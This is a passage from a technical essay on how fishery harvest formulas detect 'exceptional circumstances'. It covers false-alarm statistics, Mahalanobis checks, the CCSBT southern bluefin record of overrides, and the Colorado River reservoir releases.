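Since a 95% interval gives a false alarm in 5% of years even when the models are right, the yearly chance that at least one of k independent indices falls outside its interval is

1 − 0.95^k

If each index has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the indices are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.75% for two indices, 23% for five and 40% for ten. A protocol that checks ten indices separately each year would therefore trigger a review in about two years out of five even when nothing is wrong. The same calculation applies across years, so one index checked for ten years also has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the years are independent.

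Correlation between indices lowers these figures. If two indices always moved together, the second would add no false alarms and the rate would stay at 5%. Even at a high correlation of 0.8, the rate for two normally distributed indices is about 8%, so most of the extra false alarms remain. Correlation between years makes false alarms cluster. A large group of young fish can keep an index high for several years, so a fishery may go a long time without a false alarm and then have three in a row, which a committee could easily mistake for confirmation that the data have left the tested range.

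Scientists could reduce false alarms by widening each interval. With ten independent indices, intervals of about 99.5% would bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. But wider intervals miss more real shifts. If an index shifts by two standard deviations, a 95% interval detects the shift in 52% of years and a 99.5% interval in only 21%.

Averaging the indices before the check, as ICCAT does for Atlantic bluefin, avoids many of these false alarms. It combines ten indices into two, so the yearly false-alarm rate cannot exceed 10%. Averaging also improves detection if the whole stock changes. Suppose five independent indices of equal precision all shift by two standard deviations. Because their random errors partly cancel, the average falls outside its own 95% interval 99% of the time. But if only one of the five shifts, perhaps because a fleet has changed its gear, the average falls outside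 only about 15% of the time, whereas a separate check on that index would detect the shift 52% of the time. Averaging is therefore the better choice when a protocol is mainly meant to detect changes in the stock, but separate checks are better at finding problems with the data.

Averaging an index over several years delays detection. If an index drops by two standard deviations and stays there, its three-year average has a 21% chance of falling outside its interval in the first year, 64% in the second and 93% in the third. Checking each year separately would have an 89% chance of raising an alarm at least once in those three years, but also a 14% chance of a false alarm over three ordinary years. These figures include only observation error and assume it is independent from year to year. Averaging does not reduce the disagreement between operating models, which can make up most of an interval's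 width.

### Readings that are odd only in combination

Separate intervals ignore how indices relate to each other. Two surveys of the same fish normally rise and fall together, so one high reading and one low reading may be much stranger than either alone. Scientists can measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses how far a set of readings lies from its expected values after allowing for the usual spread and correlation:

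d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of new readings, μ is the list of expected values, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which shows how much each index varies and how closely each pair of indices varies together. Both μ and Σ come from the simulations.

Suppose two indices have a correlation of 0.8, and the scientists have rescaled both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The new readings are 1.5 and −1.5. Each lies well within its own 95% interval of −1.96 to 1.96, so the standard check gives no alarm. For two such indices the formula becomes

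d² = (1.5² + 1.5² + 2 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = 8.1 / 0.36 = 22.5

The 95% cut-off for two normally distributed indices is 5.99. This pair is far outside it because the readings are so far apart for indices with a correlation of 0.8. The difference between such indices has a standard deviation of only 0.63, and the difference here is 3, almost five times as much. If the models were right, a distance this large would occur about once in 77,000 years. If both readings had been 1.5, d² would have been 2.5, well below the cut-off.

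The joint check also misses some readings that the separate checks catch. With the same two indices, readings of 2.1 and 1.68 give a d² of 4.41, which is below the cut-off, although 2.1 is outside its own interval. The second index has the value expected given the first, so the pair is only moderately unusual. A protocol could use both checks, but it would then have the false alarms of both.

Southern bluefin may be a case for a joint check. Takahashi and Itoh noted that a trolling survey of one-year-old fish had stayed low in recent years while the longline catch rate was high. The two-year-olds being tagged were smaller than before, and purse seiners in the Great Australian Bight, which used to catch mostly three-year-olds, had caught mostly two-year-olds since 2019. Takahashi and Itoh wondered whether young fish had changed where they live along the Australian coast, which could bias the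 gene-tagging estimate. They did not treat any of this as an exceptional circumstance. A Mahalanobis distance could measure the disagreement between the trolling survey and the catch rate, but only if the operating models simulated the trolling survey as well.

### How well joint checks detect a change

Tom Carruthers and Adrian Hordyk tested a joint check in *Using management strategy evaluation to establish indicators of changing fisheries* (2018; abstract in the South Atlantic Fishery Management Council's reading list, *MSE Case Studies & Literature*, 2023). They chose five fisheries in which stock assessments had estimated a real change in recruitment, natural mortality, growth, fishing efficiency or the sizes of fish caught. They then measured the check's statistical power, which is how often it gives an alarm in simulations where a real change occurs. They repeated this for data of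 different quality and for several kinds of management, including catch limits, size limits and closed areas.

Carruthers has made the code for *Ancillary Indicators* public, and it shows how the check works. By default, the program summarises each six-year block of data with five numbers: the average catch, the trend in catches, their yearly variability, the trend in the abundance index, and the trend in the average length of the fish caught. The user simulates the fishery with the original operating model and again with a model in which something has changed. The program then calculates the Mahalanobis distance of every run from the centre of the original runs. It sets the cut-off at the distance that 5% of the original runs exceed, so unlike the 5.99 in the example, the cut-off doesn't depend on the data being normally distributed. The power is the share of changed runs beyond the cut-off.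 The program adds each new block's statistics to the earlier ones, so it compares ten numbers after 12 years and fifteen after 18.

Before setting the cut-off, the program discards any run whose distance is more than three standard deviations from the median. Among the original runs, the discarded ones are mostly extreme false alarms. Removing them lowers the cut-off, so slightly more than the stated 5% of all the original runs would exceed it. The program also discards extreme runs from the changed fishery, including the clearest detections, so the reported power could be too high or too low.

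Carruthers and Hordyk found that the power to detect a change could be high even over short periods, but that it depended on what had changed and how good the data were. It also depended strongly on the type of management, as one would expect, because a management procedure reacts to the same changes that the check is meant to detect. If a stock becomes less productive and the procedure cuts the catch in response, the index may stay near its expected level while the catch drifts away from it. A check on the index alone would miss the change, but one that included catches might detect it. A check that works under one procedure may therefore fail under another. Carruthers and Hordyk recommended that scientists test each protocol on alternative operating models before relying on it.

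New England cod and pollock gave weaker results. In *A closed-loop simulation framework and indicator approach*, Huynh, Legault and colleagues (2022) asked whether future data could show which of several operating models was right. For Gulf of Maine cod, one model assumed that since 2009 boats had caught 2.25 times what they reported. Another assumed that the natural death rate had more than doubled between 1989 and 2007, and a third combined milder versions of both. The pollock models differed mainly in how well they assumed survey nets catch the oldest fish, which can outswim the nets. The indicators included the share of mature fish in the surveys. Their success for cod varied with the management procedure and over time. They did worse overall for pollock, perhaps because the models disagreed about fish that the surveys seldom catch.

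Both stocks had come to the researchers' attention through a warning sign of another kind. In a retrospective pattern, each new year of data shifts the estimates for earlier years in the same direction. Scientists measure it with Mohn's rho, the average of

(estimate made at the time ÷ latest estimate for the same year) − 1

over the last several years. If scientists estimated in 2020 that a stock was 10,000 tonnes, and now think that it was 8,000 tonnes in 2020, that year contributes 0.25. By one rule of thumb that Huynh and colleagues cite, the value should not exceed 0.20 to 0.30 in either direction, depending on the species. A large value suggests that the assessment model is wrong, but doesn't show what is wrong with it. Even the direction of the error is uncertain, because different repairs that remove the pattern can raise or lower the biomass estimate.

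However, managers may not need to know the cause if one response works under every plausible explanation. Huynh and colleagues also tested procedures that reduce the biomass estimate according to Mohn's rho (in the example above, by dividing it by 1.25). For cod, this was better at meeting biomass goals and avoiding crashes than averaging the advice from two assessments. For pollock, both approaches met the biomass goals, but with some loss of catch.

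### A trigger for depleted bluefin

The clearest published detection rates come from a simulation of Atlantic bluefin in *Designing and Testing a Multi-Stock Spatial Management Procedure for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna* (Carruthers, 2021). Carruthers wanted a trigger that would fire when the western stock, which is much smaller than the eastern one, was badly depleted. The trigger relied mainly on the Gulf of Mexico larval survey, an index of how many adults have spawned, but also used the share of the western stock in the western Atlantic.

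Carruthers simulated one candidate procedure over 30 years on twelve operating models, for a total of 28,800 simulated years. He knew the true stock size in each year, so he could see how often the trigger fired at each level of depletion, measured relative to the biomass that gives the maximum sustainable yield, a common target. He also tried a version that smoothed the survey and added its six-year trend.

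| True size of the western stock | Simulated years (unsmoothed) | Unsmoothed trigger fired | Smoothed trigger fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below a quarter of the target | 6,137 | 99.6% | 100% |
| A quarter to a half | 3,558 | 72.8% | 94.3% |
| A half to the target | 7,230 | 29.3% | 23.3% |
| Above the target | 11,875 | 7.5% | 3.4% |

The unsmoothed trigger almost never missed a collapse, but it missed more than a quarter of the cases in which the stock was between a quarter and a half of the target, the range where an early warning would be most useful. The smoothed version did better in every row.

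The comparison between the two versions is not quite fair, though, because the smoothed results cover about 24,000 simulated years instead of 28,800. The program probably cannot calculate a six-year trend in the first five years of a run. In more than half of the missing years, the stock was below a quarter of the target. In a real fishery, scientists could calculate the trend from surveys that predate the procedure, so the gap need not matter. A more general problem is that Carruthers does not explain how he chose the boundary at which the trigger fires, and reports no test on a fresh set of simulations. If he adjusted the boundary to suit these runs, the rates in the table overstate how well the trigger works.

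They also don't measure departure from the tested range. All 28,800 years came from the operating models, so even the years with a collapsed stock lie within that range. Survey readings from many of those years would fall inside a 95% prediction interval built from the same simulations. The stock was below a quarter of the target in 21% of the simulated years, but only the lowest 2.5% of survey readings can fall below the interval, so the standard check could give a low-side alarm in at most about one in eight of those years.

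The standard check tests whether the scientists' models still describe the stock. In *Exceptional circumstances*, the International Seafood Sustainability Foundation defines the term primarily as monitoring data outside the range that the simulations covered. This definition includes a stock that grows far beyond every prediction but excludes a collapse that the models predicted. A commission that also wants to detect depletion will need a separate trigger.

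### Where to draw the line

The false-alarm rate of a depletion trigger depends on what counts as trouble. Pooling the rows for the unsmoothed trigger gives three possible answers, with the same trigger and the same simulations:

| Stock counts as in trouble below | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the target | 99.6% | 24.7% |
| Half the target | 89.8% | 15.8% |
| The target | 64.0% | 7.5% |

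People can quote the top row to make the trigger look sensitive, or the bottom row to make it look precise. Carruthers used the level of half the target in his summary.

A committee that receives an alarm needs to know how often alarms are correct. The table doesn't show this, because it also depends on how common bad years are, meaning years when the stock is below half the target. In the simulations, a third of all years were bad, and 74% of the alarms were correct. A real fishery under a procedure that works should have far fewer bad years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of years are bad. In 1,000 years, the trigger would fire in about 45 of the 50 bad years and about 150 of the 950 good ones, so only about 23% of the roughly 195 alarms would be correct.

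Whether to override on such an alarm depends on the costs. Let p be the share of alarms that are right, S what a justified override saves, and C what an unjustified one costs. Overriding on every alarm pays if

p × S > (1 − p) × C, or C / S < p / (1 − p)

With p at 23%, the limit is about 0.3. If a justified override saves a fishery $10 million in future catches, an unjustified one must cost less than about $3 million. The assumption about bad years matters a great deal:

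| Share of years with the stock below half the target (assumed) | Alarms that are right, unsmoothed | Limit on C / S | Alarms that are right, smoothed | Limit on C / S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.06 | 9% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.30 | 33% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 59% | 1.42 | 70% | 2.38 |

If a stock is in trouble 1% of the time, an automatic cut would be hard to justify with either version. At 20%, it would be worthwhile even if a mistaken cut did somewhat more harm than a justified one prevented. A trigger with fixed detection rates can therefore be a good reason to cut catches in a fishery with a history of collapse but a poor one in a fishery that has been stable for decades. Most commissions have no agreed estimate of how often their stocks are in trouble, and the operating models can provide only a rough one.

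A trigger that opens a review does much better in this calculation. If the scientists reviewing an alarm can tell whether it is true or false, a false alarm wastes only their time. At the 1% rate, about one alarm in eighteen is right, so a review is worthwhile if the resources it uses are worth less than about a twentieth of what a justified override saves. This supports the common practice of letting a trigger start a review rather than a cut.

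Another option is to wait for a second alarm. If alarms in successive years were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce false alarms from 15.8% to 2.5% and detection from 89.8% to 81%. If 5% of years were bad, about 63% of double alarms would be right. These figures are too optimistic, because false alarms are likely to repeat. Some 70% of them came from stocks between half the target and the target, and a stock in that state this year will probably still be there next year, when it could set off the same false alarm. Waiting also delays action by a year, during which a stock in real trouble goes on shrinking.

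The harm may also depend on the direction of the error. In another study on SAFMC's list, Hordyk and colleagues (2019) simulated fisheries in which the assessment persistently got one thing wrong, such as natural mortality, the age at maturity or the size of past catches. They found that an error in one direction could pose a much greater risk to catches and spawning biomass than an equal error in the other. The usual 95% interval cuts off 2.5% at each end, which would be right only if the two mistakes were equally common and equally harmful. A commission that fears a collapse more than a lost catch could raise the lower limit to the 5th percentile and leave the upper one where it is. It would then have to accept twice as many false alarms on the low side.

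### Late data and wide intervals

A trigger cannot fire until the data arrive, which can take years. Southern bluefin tuna that were two years old in 2023 hatched around 2021, but the estimate of their numbers did not enter the yearly check until August 2025. If spawning had failed in 2021, scientists would have learned of it from the gene-tagging programme four years later. A stock falling by 10% a year loses about a third of its size in that time. The estimate also contributed to the total allowable catch for 2027 to 2029, so the number of young fish in 2023 can affect catches six years later.

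Gaps in the data lengthen the delay, because the check on a missing input can only repeat an earlier result. There is no gene-tagging estimate for 2020 because pandemic restrictions, bad weather and a shortage of fish to tag stopped the fieldwork. Institutional changes in Indonesia left scientists with very few tissue samples from adult fish in the 2022/23 and 2023/24 seasons, so for a time only samples from juveniles updated the close-relative data. The procedure could still produce a TAC. Takahashi and Itoh did not count the gap as an exceptional circumstance, but they noted that the 2019 tests had assumed this work would go ahead on schedule.

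An interval can also be so wide that almost nothing falls outside it. Simulated stocks drift apart over time because small differences in births and deaths accumulate. In the invented example, the simulated stocks varied with a standard deviation of 0.3. If this grows to 0.6 after ten years, the lower limit falls from 49% to 29% of the median, so an index at the median would have to drop by 71% to trigger a review. Carruthers saw a similar effect in his bluefin simulations, where adding random variation made the range of future western biomass much wider.

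Poor data widen the interval further. Blue Matter warns in the manual for its MERA program that users may have to enter a wide range for how depleted a stock is, since this is hard to estimate without good records. A wide range reflects that uncertainty honestly and helps users choose a robust procedure, but it leaves the later check with little power to detect data outside the tested range. The check will therefore tend to raise fewer alarms in fisheries where scientists know less about the stock.

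Slow changes are the hardest to detect. In the manual's example, boats become 2% more efficient each year, so after 35 years they catch twice as many fish for the same effort. After ten years, the catch rate would overstate the stock by 22%. No single reading is likely to fall outside an interval from 49% to 203% of the median because of an error that size, but a formula that relies on the catch rate would already be setting TACs too high.

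Pooling the operating models can also hide a reading that no model predicts. Suppose half of the models predict an index near 0.5 and the other half an index near 1.5. A reading of 1.0 contradicts every model but lies in the middle of the pooled interval. The Mahalanobis distance would not flag it either, because 1.0 is the average of all the predictions. To detect the mismatch, scientists would have to compare the reading with each model separately, which would again produce many false alarms if there were dozens of models.

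The limits of the tested range are less certain than they look on a graph. Kraak and colleagues (2010) point out that simulations usually give fairly robust estimates of typical outcomes, because these are based on plenty of data, while estimates of extreme outcomes rest on few data and often on poorly supported assumptions. A 95% interval takes its limits from those extremes, so whether a reading falls just inside or just outside may depend on a guess about how often a stock has a very bad year.

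Refitting the operating models every few years narrows the interval, since the simulations then start from the present. But refitting also adjusts the models to any change that the check should have caught. Scientists can avoid this by keeping the original predictions and comparing new data with both sets. They can also measure the check's power before adopting it, as Carruthers and Hordyk advise, by simulating the changes they fear and counting how often the check detects them. A 95% check that raises an alarm in only 6% of the runs with a real change is hardly more informative than one that raises alarms at random 5% of the time.

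## What happened when the conditions were met?

CCSBT has set the catch of southern bluefin tuna by formula since 2011, and its scientific committee checks for exceptional circumstances every year. The committee and its scientific advisers have found them several times. None of these findings changed the total allowable catch, but some changed what the commission measures and how it counts catches.

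### The low survey of 2012

The Bali Procedure, the formula CCSBT adopted in 2011, used two indices, the Japanese longline catch rate and an Australian aerial survey of young tuna. In 2012 the survey index was 102. The operating models had predicted 256, with a 95% interval of 118 to 547. Kurota, Takahashi and colleagues (2012), in *A check of operating model predictions from the viewpoint of metarule invocation*, placed the reading at about the lowest 1% of the simulated values.

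The timing was awkward because the latest assessment put the spawning stock at 3–7% of its original size, and the members had just agreed to raise the total allowable catch in steps, from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to as much as 12,449 tonnes in 2014.

Kurota and colleagues nevertheless saw no need for a cut. The 2011 survey had been unusually high, and because the models assumed that errors carry over from one year to the next, it had raised the whole interval for 2012. Without that effect, the low reading would have fallen within the interval. They also looked at two robustness trials, in which the designers had tested the formula on scenarios outside the main set. One assumed a noisier survey, which widened the interval to 85–727. The other halved recruitment for four years, and by about 2015 its typical survey values were as low as the real reading. The formula had performed satisfactorily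 in both trials.

Almost any reading can be explained by a noisy survey, so the wider interval is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The formula's performance in the trial is a better argument, because it performed well whether the survey had gone wrong or young fish really were scarce. But recruitment could still have failed more severely or for longer than the trial had covered.

Kurota and colleagues concluded that the reading was technically exceptional but not severe. The committee decided instead that exceptional circumstances "had not been triggered", according to CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2012), and kept the planned 500-tonne increase for 2013. Both conclusions lead to the same catch, but the committee's is hard to reconcile with the commission's own guideline, which defined the tested range as the 95% interval from the main set of models.

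The members' one safeguard was that the TAC for 2014 would be 12,449 tonnes or the formula's next output, whichever was lower, so a second bad survey could still have stopped the last increase. *A check of operating model predictions from the viewpoint of the management* (Sakai, Takahashi and colleagues, 2013) reported a 2013 survey value of 255.7, close to the predicted 243.3. The formula then gave 14,647 tonnes a year for 2015–2017 (CCSBT, 2013), so the 12,449 tonnes for 2014 stood. *Total Allowable Catch of Southern Bluefin Tuna to Increase in 2014* (Towers, 2013) reported that the commission had agreed to raise the TAC accordingly.

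The 2012 reading was probably a false alarm. The survey mainly reflects fish aged two to four, so many of the fish it should have found in 2013 were already old enough to be counted in 2012. If those fish had been missing in 2012, they could not have been replaced within a year. Kurota and colleagues mention haze, shadows on the sea and a shift in where the fish were as possible causes. The compulsory 25% cut that Basson and Polacheck gave as an example would have unnecessarily removed about 2,700 tonnes from the 2013 TAC.

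### Catches that nobody had counted

The tests of the Bali Procedure assumed that boats would catch exactly the TAC. Members' reported catches exceeded it by 485 tonnes (about 4%) in 2013 and 354 tonnes (about 3%) in 2014. Members and countries outside the commission also caught an unknown amount that they did not report.

*Meta-rules and exceptional circumstances considerations* (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2016) describes how the committee simulated several scenarios of uncounted catch in 2014. The scenarios made little difference to the estimated state of the stock at the time, but in the worst of them the rebuilding plan might suffer substantially if the catches continued. The committee considered that scenario potentially plausible, and agreed that catches on the scale it had simulated would trigger exceptional circumstances if they were really happening. It asked the members for better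 data rather than recommending an urgent change to the TAC.

This decision is harder to defend than the one in 2012. The committee had no test showing that the formula would work, and its own simulations suggested that it might not. Two years later, little new data had become available. But a lower TAC would have been a poor remedy, because it restricts only the boats that report their catches. And no one could say how large the cut should be without knowing how much fish was going uncounted.

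The members eventually responded by agreeing to count more kinds of catch against their own limits, starting in 2016, with full accounting from 2018. They also planned to set aside part of the 2018–2020 TAC for non-members' catches before dividing the rest. Preece and colleagues warned that nobody had tested this arrangement in the simulations. The arrangement also complicates any count of overrides, because it leaves the TAC set by the formula unchanged but reduces the amount that members may catch.

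### The end of the aerial survey

Nobody flew the survey in 2015, which left the committee without recent information on young fish. On its advice, the commission restarted the survey for 2016 and 2017 and paid for a trial of gene tagging.

The 2016 reading was the highest on record and was higher than any value in the 2011 tests. Preece and colleagues considered this exceptional but saw no reason to change the TAC, partly because the reading was good news and nothing unusual had happened during the survey. That argument is incomplete, because a mistakenly high reading can lead the formula to set too large a catch. But they also reran the formula with other values for 2016. The formula's output can rise by at most 3,000 tonnes from one three-year period to the next, and it rose by the full amount in every run except those with a 2016 value below the very low 2012 reading. Only an enormous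 survey error could therefore have affected the TAC.

The survey then ended permanently, in 2017 according to *Adaptive management for southern bluefin tuna* (Takahashi, Tsuda and Itoh, 2025). This removed one of the Bali Procedure's two inputs, which the Cape Town Procedure of 2019 replaced with gene tagging. Because the old formula had already run in 2016 for 2018–2020, scientists had about three years to design and test a replacement before they needed another TAC. The new formula first ran in 2020, for 2021–2023.

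### A catch rate for places where nobody fished

In 2019 CCSBT's scientists identified another exceptional circumstance, an unusually high Japanese catch rate for 2018. To calculate the catch rate index, scientists divide the fishery into cells, each covering one area and one period, and estimate a catch rate for every cell. If no boat fished in a cell, the model fills the gap using cells with data. According to CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025), the high value resulted from how the statistical models treated these gaps.

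An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose boats fish in 40 of 100 equally weighted cells, with an average catch rate of 1.0, and the model estimates a rate of 1.5 for the other 60. The index is then 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.3, which is 30% above the boats' average catch rate. As the fleet fishes in fewer cells, the estimates for unfished cells carry more weight in the index.

CCSBT adopted a new way of calculating the index in 2022, after further simulation tests. This fixed the problem with the 2018 value, but Japanese boats continued to fish in fewer places. For 2022 to 2024, the new method again predicted high catch rates in cells without fishing. By 2024 the index was higher than in any year since the series began in 1969. Four-year-old fish strongly influenced the recent values. This could mean that many young fish were joining the stock, or that crews had started keeping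 smaller fish as their quotas grew.

For these reasons, Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, judged the 2024 value to be an exceptional circumstance or a borderline one. Takahashi and Itoh gave more weight to which side of the line the reading was on, and reported no exceptional circumstance.

Preece and colleagues also made a distinction that the usual severity test can miss. They judged the risk to the stock to be low, because a high catch rate suggests more fish, but the effect on the TAC to be high. The Cape Town Procedure calculates the new TAC as

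new TAC = old TAC × (1 + C + K) × G

where C comes from the catch rate, K from the close-relative data and G from gene tagging. CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) gives the values from the August 2025 run. The four-year average catch rate was 1.99, well above the level of about 1.42 at which it starts to raise the TAC, and this made C 0.361. K was 0.008 and G was 1, so those two inputs contributed almost nothing. The result was an increase of 37%, or 7,633 tonnes, on the existing TAC of 20,647 tonnes. The cap reduced this to 3,000 tonnes, which gave 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027–2029.

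Without the catch rate's contribution, the same calculation would have added only about 170 tonnes, so almost the whole increase depended on the input that Preece and colleagues trusted least. The cap again provided some protection, since C could have been about 60% smaller without lowering the TAC. The committee drew the members' attention to the concerns about the catch rate but agreed to use the formula.

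### A trigger caused by a budget cut

The committee did find exceptional circumstances in 2025, because of a change in funding rather than in the fish. In 2024 the commission had reduced funding for gene tagging in 2025 and 2026. *Impacts of changes to the gene-tagging program* (2025), a paper from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, explains that this changed how often tagging would take place, and possibly its scale, so the Cape Town Procedure was no longer the one scientists had tested.

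The committee kept the 2026 TAC at 20,647 tonnes and still used the formula for 2027–2029. This was reasonable in the short run, because the August 2025 calculation used tagging data from before the cut, but the cut would cause damage later. Preece and colleagues pointed out that the formula's code could not handle the reduced programme, so continuing with it would mean developing and testing a new procedure. The committee had little capacity for that in 2026, when it also had to finish new software and carry out a stock assessment. It strongly recommended that the members restore the programme and find long-term funding for it.

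The members seem to have listened. According to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin* (2025), they agreed in October 2025 to restore full funding for a key monitoring programme, presumably gene tagging.

Scientists use the label "exceptional circumstance" loosely. The formula could run despite both the missing 2020 tagging estimate and the poor tissue sampling in Indonesia, but Preece and colleagues applied the label only to the missing estimate, which they rated as low severity. The committee acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet evaluated how missing data affect the Cape Town Procedure.

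### The decision of 2026

CCSBT reports that the committee declared the 2025 catch rate exceptional but left its TAC advice unchanged, noting that the trend was upward and agreeing that the risks to the stock were low. The updated assessment projects that the stock will reach its rebuilding target by 2028, seven years early. The target is a 50% chance that reproductive output exceeds 30% of its initial level.

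The TAC was calculated in August 2025 from catch rates up to 2024, so the exceptional 2025 value was not used. In 2026, the committee only had to decide whether that value gave it reason to doubt the TAC it had already recommended. If the three-year cycle continues, the formula will next be run in 2028, and its four-year average will probably include 2025. A falsely high 2025 value would then directly affect the TAC for 2030–2032.

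The committee's reasoning is sound if the high catch rate reflects more fish. If it comes from empty cells or from crews keeping smaller tuna, an upward trend in the same index is not reassuring. The assessment offers some support because it also uses other kinds of data, but it isn't fully independent, since CCSBT's assessments use the catch rate too. Its range for the current stock, 21–37% of the initial level, has the same lower end as the range in the 2023 assessment. The committee can settle the question in the full review of the Cape Town Procedure due in 2027, before the value is used in a calculation.

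### Fifteen years without an override

| Year of check | What the scientists found | Who judged it exceptional | Effect on the TAC | Other response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Aerial survey below its interval | Kurota and colleagues, but not the committee | None | Closer monitoring of the survey |
| 2014 | Possible large uncounted catches | The committee, if the catches were real | None | Members agreed to count more of their catches |
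| 2016 | Record-high aerial survey, above the tested range | Preece and colleagues | None | None needed for the TAC |
| 2019 | Anomalously high catch rate for 2018 | CCSBT's scientists | None | New catch-rate series in 2022 |
| 2025 | Reduced gene tagging | The committee | None | Members apparently restored the funding |
| 2025 | Catch rate for 2024 at the edge of its interval | Preece and colleagues, tentatively | None | Call for further review |
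| 2026 | High catch rate for 2025 | The committee | None | Advice left unchanged |

The committee declared exceptional circumstances in at least three years, once conditionally, and individual papers report several more cases. None of these cases led to a change in the TAC.

In four of these cases an index value fell outside the tested range, and three of the four were too high. Four is not many more than chance would produce. Checking two or three inputs against a 95% interval every year for fifteen years would produce 1.5 to 2.25 false alarms on average, and four or more in roughly 7–19% of such records if the readings were independent. The list therefore gives little reason to think that the stock often left the tested range, although the high catch rates may share a cause, the contraction of the Japanese fleet.

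The formulas may never have been overridden because they were robust enough not to need it. The stock's recovery supports this. The committee's later assessments put reproductive output at 10% of its initial level in 2009, 20% in the 2020 assessment and 28% in the latest, even as the TAC rose from 9,449 tonnes to 23,647 tonnes. (The 3–7% from 2011 measured spawning biomass, so it can't be compared directly.) If any of the decisions to leave the TAC alone had been a serious mistake, the stock should have recovered more slowly.

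But the recovery only partly tests the total allowable catches (TACs), because boats caught less than they were allowed. Takahashi and Itoh list reported catches below the TAC in every year from 2017 to 2024, by 386 to 2,513 tonnes a year and almost 8,300 tonnes in total. Unreported catches offset some of this. The stock might have recovered a little more slowly if the fleets had used their full limits, but we can't tell from the record by how much.

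The other explanation is that the provision doesn't constrain the committee, because it can always judge the severity to be low. The 2012 decision fits this best. An index fell outside the interval, which the guideline listed as an example of exceptional circumstances, but the committee decided that nothing had been triggered. In 2014 it accepted that the danger was plausible and still left the TAC unchanged, so a sceptic could fairly ask what evidence would have been enough.

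The responses other than TAC changes count against this reading. Members counted more of their catches, restarted a survey and apparently reversed a budget cut, all of which left them with less fish or less money. CCSBT has also shown that it will abandon a formula in an extreme case, as it did before 2011 when it learned that catches had been under-reported for years. The absence of overrides is also partly what the provision was meant to achieve. After the record survey in 2016 and the high catch rate in 2026, a commission free to adjust the TAC at will might have raised it beyond the cap, but CCSBT kept to the formula.

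The provision seems to have worked well for finding faults in the monitoring, but its power to change a dangerous TAC remains untested. A decisive test would require a case in which the formula's output was clearly too high, the evidence was good, and a cut would have hurt the members. None of the cases meets all three conditions. In 2012 the evidence was a single reading, and in 2014 the size of the problem was unknown. Fifteen yearly checks without an override are also a small sample. If each year had independently had an 18% chance of needing an override, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the fifteen years needed one.

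The Greenland halibut and Indian Ocean swordfish cases described earlier provide little evidence either way, because the scientists did not advise setting the formula aside in either case.

Limits on yearly changes may explain much of the stability. In 2025, for example, the formula for Indian Ocean bigeye tuna gave an unconstrained TAC of 175,005 tonnes, more than double the existing 80,583 tonnes, according to IOTC (2026). An assessment that year put the spawning stock at 98% of the level that supports the maximum sustainable yield, which gives little reason to think the stock can support twice the catch. A 15% limit on increases brought the TAC down to 92,670 tonnes, and the scientific committee endorsed that figure. The cap made an override less urgent, but it only slows the rise. If the formula kept giving the same output, the TAC would reach 175,005 tonnes after six such steps, so the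 scientists have several rounds to find out whether the formula or the assessment is wrong.

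## How do river and wildlife rules provide for conditions they were not designed for?

CCSBT went fifteen years without overriding its formula, but the US Interior Department has repeatedly taken extraordinary measures on the Colorado River since 2021 to keep one reservoir from falling too low. When it cut that reservoir's planned release in 2022, it relied on a general power to depart from the rule rather than a list of triggers. Override arrangements for flood-control dams work much faster than any fishery's, while those for duck hunting are built around a yearly survey.

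### The Colorado River rule of 2007

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in seven US states and northwestern Mexico. Its two largest reservoirs are Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, downstream behind Hoover Dam. The Interior Department's Bureau of Reclamation operates both. Water released from Powell flows into Mead, which supplies Arizona, California and Nevada, so holding water back in Powell lowers Mead.

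The Interior Department's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages and Coordinated Operations* (2007) tied Lake Powell's yearly release to the lake's projected level on 1 January. If that level was at least 3,525 feet above sea level but below 3,575, the release was 7.48 million acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). It rose to 8.23 million if Lake Mead was projected to be below 1,025 feet. Other bands had their own formulas, and officials could adjust some releases in spring, once they had a snowmelt forecast.

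Under this rule, releases changed little as the reservoirs fell. Powell could drop almost 50 feet within the middle band without any change in its release. Deliveries from Mead fell in three steps, from the normal 7.5 maf to 7.167, 7.083 and finally 7.0 maf. The last step applied however far Mead fell below 1,025 feet, and it cut deliveries by less than 7% from normal. A drought plan added cuts in 2019, but the reservoirs kept falling.

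The modelling behind the guidelines relied mainly on flows recorded since 1906. Flows then fell well below average in nearly half of the years from 2008 to 2025.

### The cut of 2022

Interior worries most about the 3,490-foot level. Below it, Glen Canyon Dam cannot generate electricity, and water can leave only through outlet pipes that engineers are reluctant to rely on for long. At 3,370 feet, water would stop flowing regularly through the dam.

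On 8 April 2022 the Interior Department (2022) proposed to the seven states that it cut the year's release from 7.48 to 7.0 maf. It cited Section 6 of the 2007 guidelines, on coordinating the two reservoirs, and Section 7.D, which allowed departures in extraordinary circumstances. Neither section set a lake level at which such a cut should happen. Tanya Trujillo, the assistant secretary responsible for water, argued in effect that the reservoir was leaving the tested range, saying that the dam was approaching conditions of which Interior had "only very limited actual operating experience" (Los Angeles Times, 2022).

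The states had two weeks to comment, and all seven agreed. Interior announced the cut on 3 May, 25 days after proposing it. The bureau had held back 350,000 of the 480,000 acre-feet earlier in the year, so the decision added only 130,000 and meant that the rest would not be released later that year. Together, the 480,000 acre-feet and another 500,000 from Flaming Gorge, a reservoir 455 river miles upstream, amounted to about 16 feet of water in Powell, according to S&P Global.

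An override can set off unintended cuts if it changes the input to a second formula. Holding water in Powell would lower Mead, and Mead's level determined how much water Arizona and Nevada lost the following year. Interior's letter therefore also addressed the next year's releases and shortage levels, and proposed giving the states more certainty about both.

### The larger cut of 2026

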